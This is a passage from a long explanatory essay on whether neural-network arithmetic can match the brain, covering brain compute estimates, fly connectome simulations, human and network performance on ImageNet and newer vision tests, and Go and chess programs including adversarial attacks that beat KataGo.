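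This assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, and that the rest of the brain works in a similar way. Newer networks that predict the spikes of single retinal cells take at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, by Carlsmith's figures. If each of the million cells that send signals from the eye to the brain needed its own network, the retina would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Moravec's scaling would give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody knows how exact a copy has to be. He is a little reassured that the mechanistic range isn't much too low by comparing the visual cortex with image-recognition networks, which resemble it in some ways.

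### Does more detail matter?

Some neuroscientists suspect the simple count misses most of what the brain does. In one set of recordings that Carlsmith describes, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies. Since energy is scarce in the brain, those spikes probably do something useful. Neurons also signal through direct electrical connections and through chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also take part.

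The main reply is that one cell can affect another only through the signals it sends, so a model that gets these signals right can leave out most of the chemistry that produces them. For dendrites, Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on the report, suggested a limit on the extra computation. If each addition counts as 1 FLOP and each nonlinear step as 10, a neuron that sums 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear step needs 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each sum 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more of these steps than inputs, so the computation can rise at most about elevenfold.

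That limit is less reassuring than it looks. Carlsmith's count is so low only because it assigns operations to spikes, which are rare. If every branch needs updating every millisecond, the total could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. This is probably the largest uncertainty about how much arithmetic it takes to model a neuron's firing.

Some evidence suggests that exact details can be unimportant. In the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce a rhythm that drives the muscles, and very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce almost the same rhythm. But this is a small circuit with a known function. For most of the brain, nobody knows what a given circuit is for, so nobody can check which of its details are unnecessary.

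Learning is a separate problem. Artificial networks learn by back-propagation, which calculates corrections to their weights by working backwards from the error at the output. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, called it an open question how the brain could do this. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes one proposal, in which the error is the difference between two successive states of the same neurons, so no separate cells have to carry it. Whether matrix computation is enough in principle doesn't depend on which learning rule the brain uses. The rule could matter a lot in practice, though, because people can get used to a new tool within minutes, and a robot that needed thousands of attempts would not match them.

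### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

A wiring diagram of a nervous system leaves a lot out. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing power was not the main reason.

Simple models of the fruit fly have done better. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons with about 50 million synapses. All the neurons were identical leaky cells with a threshold, and the number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also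 predicted which neurons in between were involved, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions tested.

The team had to choose one number by hand, the strength of a single synapse. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They left out electrical connections, slow chemical signals, the shapes of the neurons, and the brain's activity at rest.

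In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network from the wiring diagram of 64 types of cell involved in seeing motion. The diagram didn't include the properties of the cells or the strengths of the synapses, so they found these by training the network to detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neurons, yet the trained network's activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies.

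Both results support the view that sums and thresholds capture much of what these circuits do. But the circuits are close to the senses or the muscles, and unlike a living fly, neither model learns after it is built.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A fast typist hits about ten keys per second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries about one bit. They get similar figures for people solving Rubik's cubes and playing video games. The senses take in around a billion bits per second.

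This supports Hotz's choice of a keyboard and mouse as outputs, at least for a person's decisions, because such a narrow channel can carry them. But we can infer little from it about how much computation the decisions take, since the answer to a question like "Is this theorem true?" is one bit no matter how long the proof is.

For skilled movement, the figure of 10 bits per second understates the information needed to control the muscles, because it counts only differences in behaviour that affect the result. Someone who never spills when carrying a full glass across a room conveys almost no information by this measure, because the outcome is always the same. Yet their nervous system keeps adjusting dozens of muscles as they walk. A controller limited to 10 bits per second could pick only one of about 1,000 commands each second for all those muscles together, which is far too coarse.

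### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a robot computer that went on sale in 2025, draws up to 130. Nvidia rates it at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, using 4-bit numbers and weight tables in which half the entries are zero. Without those zeros, it does about 10¹⁵, which is Carlsmith's figure for a brain, but its 4-bit numbers are less precise than the 8-bit numbers he thinks would be adequate.

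Whether the brain is more efficient than the chip depends on which estimate is right. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does the same work as the chip on less than a sixth of the power. If it takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip is already more efficient.

A robot with this computer isn't as skilled as a person, and one reason is memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, and Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes, about 800 times less. Reading that memory is also slow, which is the bottleneck Hotz described. At roughly 273 gigabytes per second, reading all of it once takes almost half a second. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory is not a constraint.

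They also leave out training, which takes far more computing than using the finished network. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training data for hands is also harder to get, because a person or machine has to physically touch things to collect it.

A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would replace only the brain's part of a task, and no computer can make up for signals that a robot's sensors don't supply.

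## Recognising objects in pictures

When a network misidentifies an object in a photograph, a lack of sensors doesn't explain the error, because people can name the object from the same pixels. Recognising objects in pictures therefore tests the matrix computation and its training more directly than any manual task does.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for this work, is a list of 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a brightness for red, green and blue. A convolutional network begins by sliding small tables of weights, called filters, across the picture. Take a filter of three rows, each reading −1, 0, 1, and a strip of a black-and-white picture in which each of three rows reads 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 1. At each position the computer multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the products:

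| Columns covered | Pixels in each row | Sum | After max(0, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 1, 1, 9 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 9, 9 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 to 6 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 9, 9, 1 | −24 | 0 |

The output is high only where the picture changes from dark to bright, left to right, so this filter detects one kind of edge. Engineers choose the size of the filters, but training sets the weights. Many trained networks have edge detectors like this in their first layer.

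Reusing the same weights at every position greatly reduces how many are needed. A table connecting all 150,528 inputs to one output per pixel would have about 7.6 billion weights, while a 3 × 3 colour filter has 27. Reuse also means that a cat's ear produces the same response anywhere in the picture. The operation is still a matrix multiplication, because the computer can copy each patch into a row of one table, put each filter in a column of another, and multiply the two. With 64 filters, that takes about 170 million FLOPs.

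Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of the design, published in English in 1979, on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks uses this history to argue that machine vision succeeded through engineered front ends.

The second layer applies its own filters to the outputs of the first. Each output of a 3 × 3 filter there depends on a 5 × 5 area of the original picture. Most networks also shrink the grid between some layers, for example by keeping only the largest number in each small square. After enough layers, a single number can depend on the whole picture. Early layers tend to detect edges and colours, and later ones tend to detect things like fur, wheels or faces.

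The last layer produces one score per label. To turn the scores into probabilities, the computer raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If "cat" scores 3, "fox" 1 and "bucket" 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, and the network's answer is "cat".

### Patches instead of filters

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which processes a picture much as a language model processes a sentence. It cuts the picture into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, multiplies the 768 numbers in each square by a table of weights, and adds a code for the square's position. Each square is then represented by a list of numbers, as each word is in a language model.

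The squares then exchange information through a step called attention. Three more tables of weights turn each square's list into a query, a key and a value. The computer multiplies one square's query by each of the 196 squares' keys, number by number, and adds up the products for each key, which gives 196 scores. It converts these to percentages in the same way as the label scores, and uses them to mix the 196 values into a new list for that square. A square with an ear can therefore use information from a square with a tail at the far side of the picture in the first layer, while in a convolutional network this takes many layers.

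This drops most of what convolution builds in. The network has to learn from examples that neighbouring squares belong together. Some structure remains, because the pixels within a square stay together and every square goes through the same tables. Image-GPT went further. According to *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021), it removed most or all of the usual assumptions about vision, replaced each pixel's colour with one of 512 codes, and learned from scratch how pixels relate.

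A network with less built-in structure needs more data. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that with about 1.3 million training pictures, vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size. After training on much larger collections, the transformers were equally or more accurate. Convolution therefore reduces the data needed but isn't necessary, at least where the internet can supply hundreds of millions of pictures.

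### The 5.1% human

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the web, labelled by crowd workers. Its organisers ran a yearly contest, which from 2012 used a fixed set of 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could give five labels per test picture and made an error if the official label wasn't among them. A convolutional network now known as AlexNet won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

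*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports how well people did at the task. Untrained people did badly, mainly because they didn't know which categories were on the list, so the organisers used two annotators who had practised. Each labelled about one picture a minute, with 13 example pictures beside each category. The annotator who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%.

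In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%. Its title included the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", but the human level was one person's score on 1,500 pictures. With that many pictures, chance alone makes the score uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction, so the result was a tie. Two annotators also labelled the same 204 pictures. If a picture counts as correct when either of them got it right, their joint error was 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet, although this gives the people up to ten guesses per picture instead of five.

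The labels were less reliable than they had seemed. The organisers had found wrong labels on about 0.3% of the 1,500 pictures, but they had checked only the pictures that the person or the network got wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures in another ImageNet test set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed none.

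Some networks still match or outperform people in better comparisons. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tried several hundred networks on a version of the test that allows several correct labels. Other researchers had spent a year measuring five people's performance on this version. Of the networks, 111 scored within the human range and four scored above it. Matrix arithmetic is therefore sufficient in practice for naming the objects in ordinary photographs.

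General-purpose AI models aren't the best at recognising objects in pictures. With the corrected labels and one guess per picture, Volkov and colleagues measured 91.4% for EVA-02, a specialised vision network, and 77.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But they cite an earlier study in which trained annotators reviewed difficult pictures where they disagreed with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and accepted the model's answer in about half the cases. By 2026, ImageNet scores depended as much on the quality of the labels as on how well a model recognised objects.

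### Where people still lead in 2026

Some visual tasks that used to be hard for AI models are now close to solved. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right control in screenshots of professional software. On a test of reading printed string quartets, the model scored 0.84 out of 1, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

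People do far better than models on questions about what a scene implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why somebody stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1% correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. It scored 6.6% without the pictures, so guessing from the wording explains little of its score.

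The researchers sorted more than 8,500 failures by cause. About 53% were errors about things visible in the picture, such as a missed detail or a misidentified object, and 41% about things the picture only implied. Only 5% came from faulty logic. On questions about whether an action was feasible or something was within reach, more than half the failures came from misjudging size and fit, which would be a problem for a robot that had to act on the answer.

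Models are also weak at counting. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three annotators had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts, but it scored only 27.5% on counting.

Neither test is a fair sample of what vision involves. Su and colleagues kept only questions that were easy for people and then removed those that models had mastered, which is the selection Narayanan criticised in Moravec's paradox. Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which all their reviewers agreed, which probably raises the human score. Difficult test sets can also contain many errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of pictures are mislabelled in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that networks tend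 to get wrong.

A gap of almost 40 percentage points is too large for selection alone to explain, but it's shrinking quickly. On Guo and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and its successor scored 53.6%. The limits of matrix arithmetic can't have changed between the two models, so much of the earlier gap must have come from training or the model's design.

### Matching scores, errors and methods

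A network may match a person's score at recognising objects while getting different pictures wrong. Even if it gets the same pictures wrong, it may not work as the brain does.

For a task like naming objects, matching people's score shows that the arithmetic is sufficient in practice. "Sufficient in principle" is stricter because it requires a person's outputs, including the mistakes. But it only requires that some network could produce them, so one trained network's strange errors don't refute it. When the standard is matching a whole person, strange errors matter if they have serious consequences. A household robot that very occasionally mistakes a hand for a towel isn't doing what a person does, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. None of the three readings requires a network to use the brain's method.

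The 2014 comparison was an early measure of whether people and networks make errors on the same pictures. Of the 1,500 pictures, GoogLeNet got about 102 wrong, the first annotator got about 76 wrong, and both got 30 wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 5. The two annotators both labelled 204 of the pictures and shared 5 errors, compared with about 1 expected if their errors had been unrelated. As far as such small numbers can show, the network and the first annotator shared errors about as often, relative to chance, as the two annotators did.

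The types of error were different, though. Confusion between similar breeds and species, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog on the list, accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, and 13% involved photographs with artistic filters. None of the annotator's errors came from an object being small or thin, and only one involved a filtered photograph.

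Networks' errors have since become more like people's in some ways. Linsley and colleagues cite several studies in which more accurate networks also had more human-like patterns of error. In 2014, people had an advantage when identifying an object required reading text in the picture. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was about 9 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than on single-object pictures in general. But today's models also share failures on questions that almost everyone finds easy. When five or more models failed the same question in the test by Guo and colleagues, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

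**Texture and shape.** In a 2018 experiment, researchers put the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat. People nearly always went by the outline and answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". An earlier hint of this appeared in the 2014 contest results. Even when the organisers took the best entry for each category, accuracy was 90.5% for objects without texture, such as punching bags, and 94.6% for objects with a little texture.

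Larger networks have closed most of this gap. Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer from 2023 with 22 billion weights, classified 87% of such conflicting pictures by shape, compared with about 96% for people. Drawings and toys are a related test, because they often keep an object's shape but lose its usual surface. On these, Volkov and colleagues found that the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, fell by 9.8 percentage points, while GPT-5.4's fell by only 2.3. However, GPT-5.4 started from a lower level, and EVA-02 was the most accurate on these pictures, at 87.3%. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps.

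**Altered pictures.** Networks make their least human errors on pictures that somebody has altered to fool them. An attacker can work out how each pixel affects a score with the same calculus that training uses to correct weights. A single weighted sum shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it has 150,528 weights, each either 0.01 or -0.01, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes every pixel value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.015. Both would be practically invisible to a person, but an extra 5.9 would make the network classify the cat in the earlier example as a bucket.

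Newer networks seem to have made the least progress here. Training on altered pictures helps, but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. The provably robust networks described earlier were far less accurate than ordinary networks, but proof is a stricter standard than withstanding every known attack. The comparison with people is also a bit unfair, because an attacker can read a network's weights and calculate the worst possible change, which nobody can do with a brain.

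Networks can also recognise an object correctly by using different parts of a picture than people do. In a game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of pictures they considered important for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The closest match was a network trained to resist alterations to pictures, which captured about half the variation in the human marks. More accurate networks matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks' answers and their sensitivity to altered pictures both became more like those of people. The arithmetic stayed the same, so the difference between networks and people comes at least partly from training.

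### Predicting the activity of visual cortex

The strongest early evidence that networks also work like brains came from monkeys. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed monkeys 5,760 computer-generated pictures of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. The objects varied in position, size and angle and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. Electrodes recorded the responses at 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last main stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects.

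The team ran thousands of convolutional networks on the same pictures. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's outputs to the responses to some of the pictures, then tested it on the others. Networks that named the objects more accurately also tended to predict the neural responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among networks selected for naming.

They then built a four-layer network for recognising objects and trained it on pictures of entirely different objects from those in the test pictures. It matched people at naming the test objects, and its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. ("Explainable" leaves out the part of a neuron's response that changes when the monkey sees the same picture again.) The middle layers predicted responses well in V4, which provides IT's main input.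 Only the final weighted sums were fitted to brain recordings. Naming alone can't explain the match, because a hypothetical model given every correct label predicted the neurons less well.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this pattern had reversed. They tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys, and the more accurate networks tended to predict IT less well. One network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet did no better than another with 74.3%. In their 2025 paper, Linsley and colleagues put the turning point at about 70% accuracy. The best networks at that point explained about half the variance, roughly what the field had achieved in 2014.

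A much larger comparison found no general decline. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. With more training data and computing power, the networks' predictions of the recordings improved and then levelled off. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement with the 2023 study, which compared ready-made networks by accuracy and used only 14 pictures per monkey. Gokce and colleagues mostly varied the scale of training within a controlled set of networks. Both studies show that making networks bigger or more accurate eventually stops improving these predictions, though not that better networks must become less brain-like.

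A network's accuracy at predicting brain activity is weak evidence about how the network works. Gokce and colleagues improved predictions most by using more brain recordings to fit the final weighted sums, without changing the network. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) describes cases in which networks with random weights predicted human brain responses about as accurately as trained networks, although they captured different parts of the responses.

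In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test using brain scans of ten people who watched short videos. The best of 47 networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The researchers then examined how each brain region's activity relates to that of every other region. This pattern was very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce it.

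How networks recognise objects affects how strongly their success in vision suggests that they could also handle touch. If they recognised objects the way visual cortex does, the ferret rerouting experiment would be a reason to expect the same approach to work for signals from the skin. But networks can match people at naming objects while relying on different features, so their success with photographs is only modest evidence that they can learn to use a hand.

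## Playing Go

A Go position contains far less information than a photograph but is much harder to judge. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Since 2016, programs that combine neural networks with search have beaten the best professionals, though amateurs can still judge some positions better than these programs.

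### Why listing the moves fails

A computer could play Go perfectly if it could list every continuation to the end of the game and work backwards from the results. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game. That makes 250¹⁵⁰ possible games, or about 10³⁶⁰, which is far too many to list. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns, has about 10¹²³, which is also far too many.

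Chess programs get around this by looking ahead as far as time allows and then estimating who is ahead, for instance by counting the pieces. This doesn't work in Go, because all stones are alike and a stone's usefulness may depend on a fight that reaches it fifty moves later. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called Go very hard for computers "because it's so aesthetic" in Studiogiochi's *Demis Hassabis iterview* (2015). The best programs at the time played out thousands of semi-random games from each position and counted the wins, which was enough for strong amateur play.

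"Intuition" is a vague word, but it includes the ability to judge a position without working through the moves that could follow, which is easy to test. A network judges positions this way whenever it evaluates a board in a single pass.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The input to DeepMind's AlphaGo was a stack of 48 grids of 19 × 19 numbers. They recorded features such as the colour of each stone and the number of empty points next to each group. Two of the grids showed whether a "ladder" would work. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens to capture at every move, often right across the board. A conventional program worked out the ladders in advance, so the network didn't have to.

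The policy network, a convolutional network with 13 layers, turned this input into a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 28 million positions from strong players' games on an internet server, after which it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Without any look-ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games per move.

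The value network predicted the winner from a position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was about twice as large on new games as on the training games. The team therefore generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. A tree search combined the networks with quick simulated games. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

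AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games, the ladder grids and the quick simulated games. Its input was only 17 grids of zeros and ones: the player's stones now and at each of the seven previous steps, the same for the opponent, and whose turn it is. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating one. From these 6,137 numbers, a single network computed 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, and a value from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

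Training began with random weights and repeated the following steps:

1. For each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and plays a move that the search favoured.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's preferences and its value moves closer to the actual result.

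The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network therefore learns to guess immediately the moves that used to take 1,600 explorations to find, and the next search starts from better guesses. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

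### Choosing what to explore

The search builds a tree of positions. Each exploration starts from the current board and, at every position already in the tree, follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the number of tries for all moves from that position together, and c is a constant that controls how readily the search tries neglected moves. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 explorations:

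| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.60 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 19 | 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | **0.20** |
| C | −0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 × 10 / 2 = 0.25 | 0.05 |

The remaining 5% of probability is spread over hundreds of other moves. A has done best so far, but the search tries B next because it has explored B less. It follows B to a position that isn't in the tree yet and runs the network on it once. Say the value is −0.75, almost a certain loss. B's average drops to 0.01 and its total to about 0.15, so the search returns to A next. When the search ends in a serious game, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

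### How much of the skill is search?

Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. One pass through the larger AlphaGo Zero network takes about 33 billion FLOPs, while applying the formula to every legal move takes a few thousand.

Measured by playing strength, however, the network is much weaker without search. On the Elo scale used to rate Go players, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

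Still, the network's 3,055 is a professional's rating. Fan Hui's was 2,908, and the version of AlphaGo that beat him had 3,144. *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts the full AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. That places those players roughly 600 points above the network alone, which would win about 3% of its games against them. One pass through the network is therefore enough to play at a professional level, but not at the level of the best humans.

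Search without a deep network was weaker than either the network alone or the two combined. Crazy Stone, the best of the older programs in DeepMind's 2016 tournament, had a rating of 1,929. The network and search are so much stronger together than alone that dividing the credit into percentages would be meaningless. The network's own rating of 3,055 also depends heavily on search, which produced its training targets.

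The result is evidence against the idea that a trained network, run once per move, was enough for superhuman play in practice. It doesn't affect the claim that matrix arithmetic is sufficient in principle, because a fixed amount of search is an ordinary program of the kind that Hwang and colleagues reduced to additions and multiplications. Human Go players also search, by reading ahead.

### Chess without search

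Chess tests more directly how much planning one pass can replace. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play, it rates each legal move in a separate pass and plays the one with the highest rating.

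In fast games against people on the site Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. But Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds to produce each estimate in that data, which took almost 9,000 days of computing in total. The network can play without searching because its weights contain a compressed version of what Stockfish's search found.

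The network's rating against other programs was only 2,299. Programs play on in lost positions where people tend to resign, and the network sometimes failed to win a won game because it switched between winning plans. The researchers had Stockfish step in when all the top moves looked winning. A chess master who studied the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people.

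DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess from self-play, shows a similar gap. In an interview that Chess for All Ages (2018) quotes, Hassabis called it "sort of like a very intuitive player". In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, search still improved it and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, by more than 400 points:

| Program | Best network alone | With 400 explorations per move |
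|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | not tested |

Newer networks have become better at judging positions without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that recognises a fortress, a position in which the weaker side is safe however long the other attacks. Looking a few moves further ahead helps little there because nothing changes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another network from the Leela project, using one pass per move, won all five games against a player rated above 2,100.

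The remaining weakness is probably in long forced sequences, where one overlooked reply changes the result. As with the cup game, a network can't follow an arbitrarily long sequence in a single pass, though it can learn shortcuts for many of them. For example, beginners learn ladders in their first lessons because each move is obvious, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### The cost of learning Go

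A professional who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million, over 260 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates how much more experience the program needed, because people also learn from teachers, books and other people's games, while AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules.

The amount of computation is closer to a human's than this suggests. Assuming about 200 moves per game, the 40 days of training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, well over 99% of them spent choosing moves in self-play. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the rate Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match human task performance, would take about ten years to do that many. Estimates for the brain range over many powers of ten, so we can say only that the two amounts are not obviously far apart.

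Later programs learned with much less computation. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, had trained for the equivalent of 513 days on one V100 graphics chip when it beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. At 300 watts, that training would use 3.7 megawatt-hours, about what a 20-watt brain uses in 21 years. However, KataGo had some hand-made help, including a grid that marks ladders.

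The power AlphaGo used during play fell quickly from version to version. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give a chip power rating of over 40,000 watts for the version that beat Fan Hui and about 10,000 watts for the one that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used four chips, down from 48 in the Lee Sedol version. If each chip drew about as much power, AlphaGo Zero used about 800 watts, 40 times as much as a brain. But a single pass through its network takes only as many operations as the brain performs in 33 microseconds by Carlsmith's estimate. If his estimate is right, either very little of a professional's brain is at work on the game or the brain plays Go very inefficiently.

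### Rings that KataGo misjudges

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and gradually moving to stronger ones that searched more. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

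The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. A simple ban on early passes stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and it exploited a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

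| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person in normal play when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

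People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a professional. Other players have used the trick to beat several other leading programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

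Wu responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. The old adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new adversary still won 56% of games against KataGo's network from May 2024, at 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 positions.
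- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final network could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A newly trained one won 42% of games at 65,536 positions, and another won 81% at 512 positions after less than 5% of the computing spent on the defence.
- **A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network.** It reached professional level and lost to ring attacks too.

The third result makes convolution an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself gets little practice with shapes that neither side would normally make.

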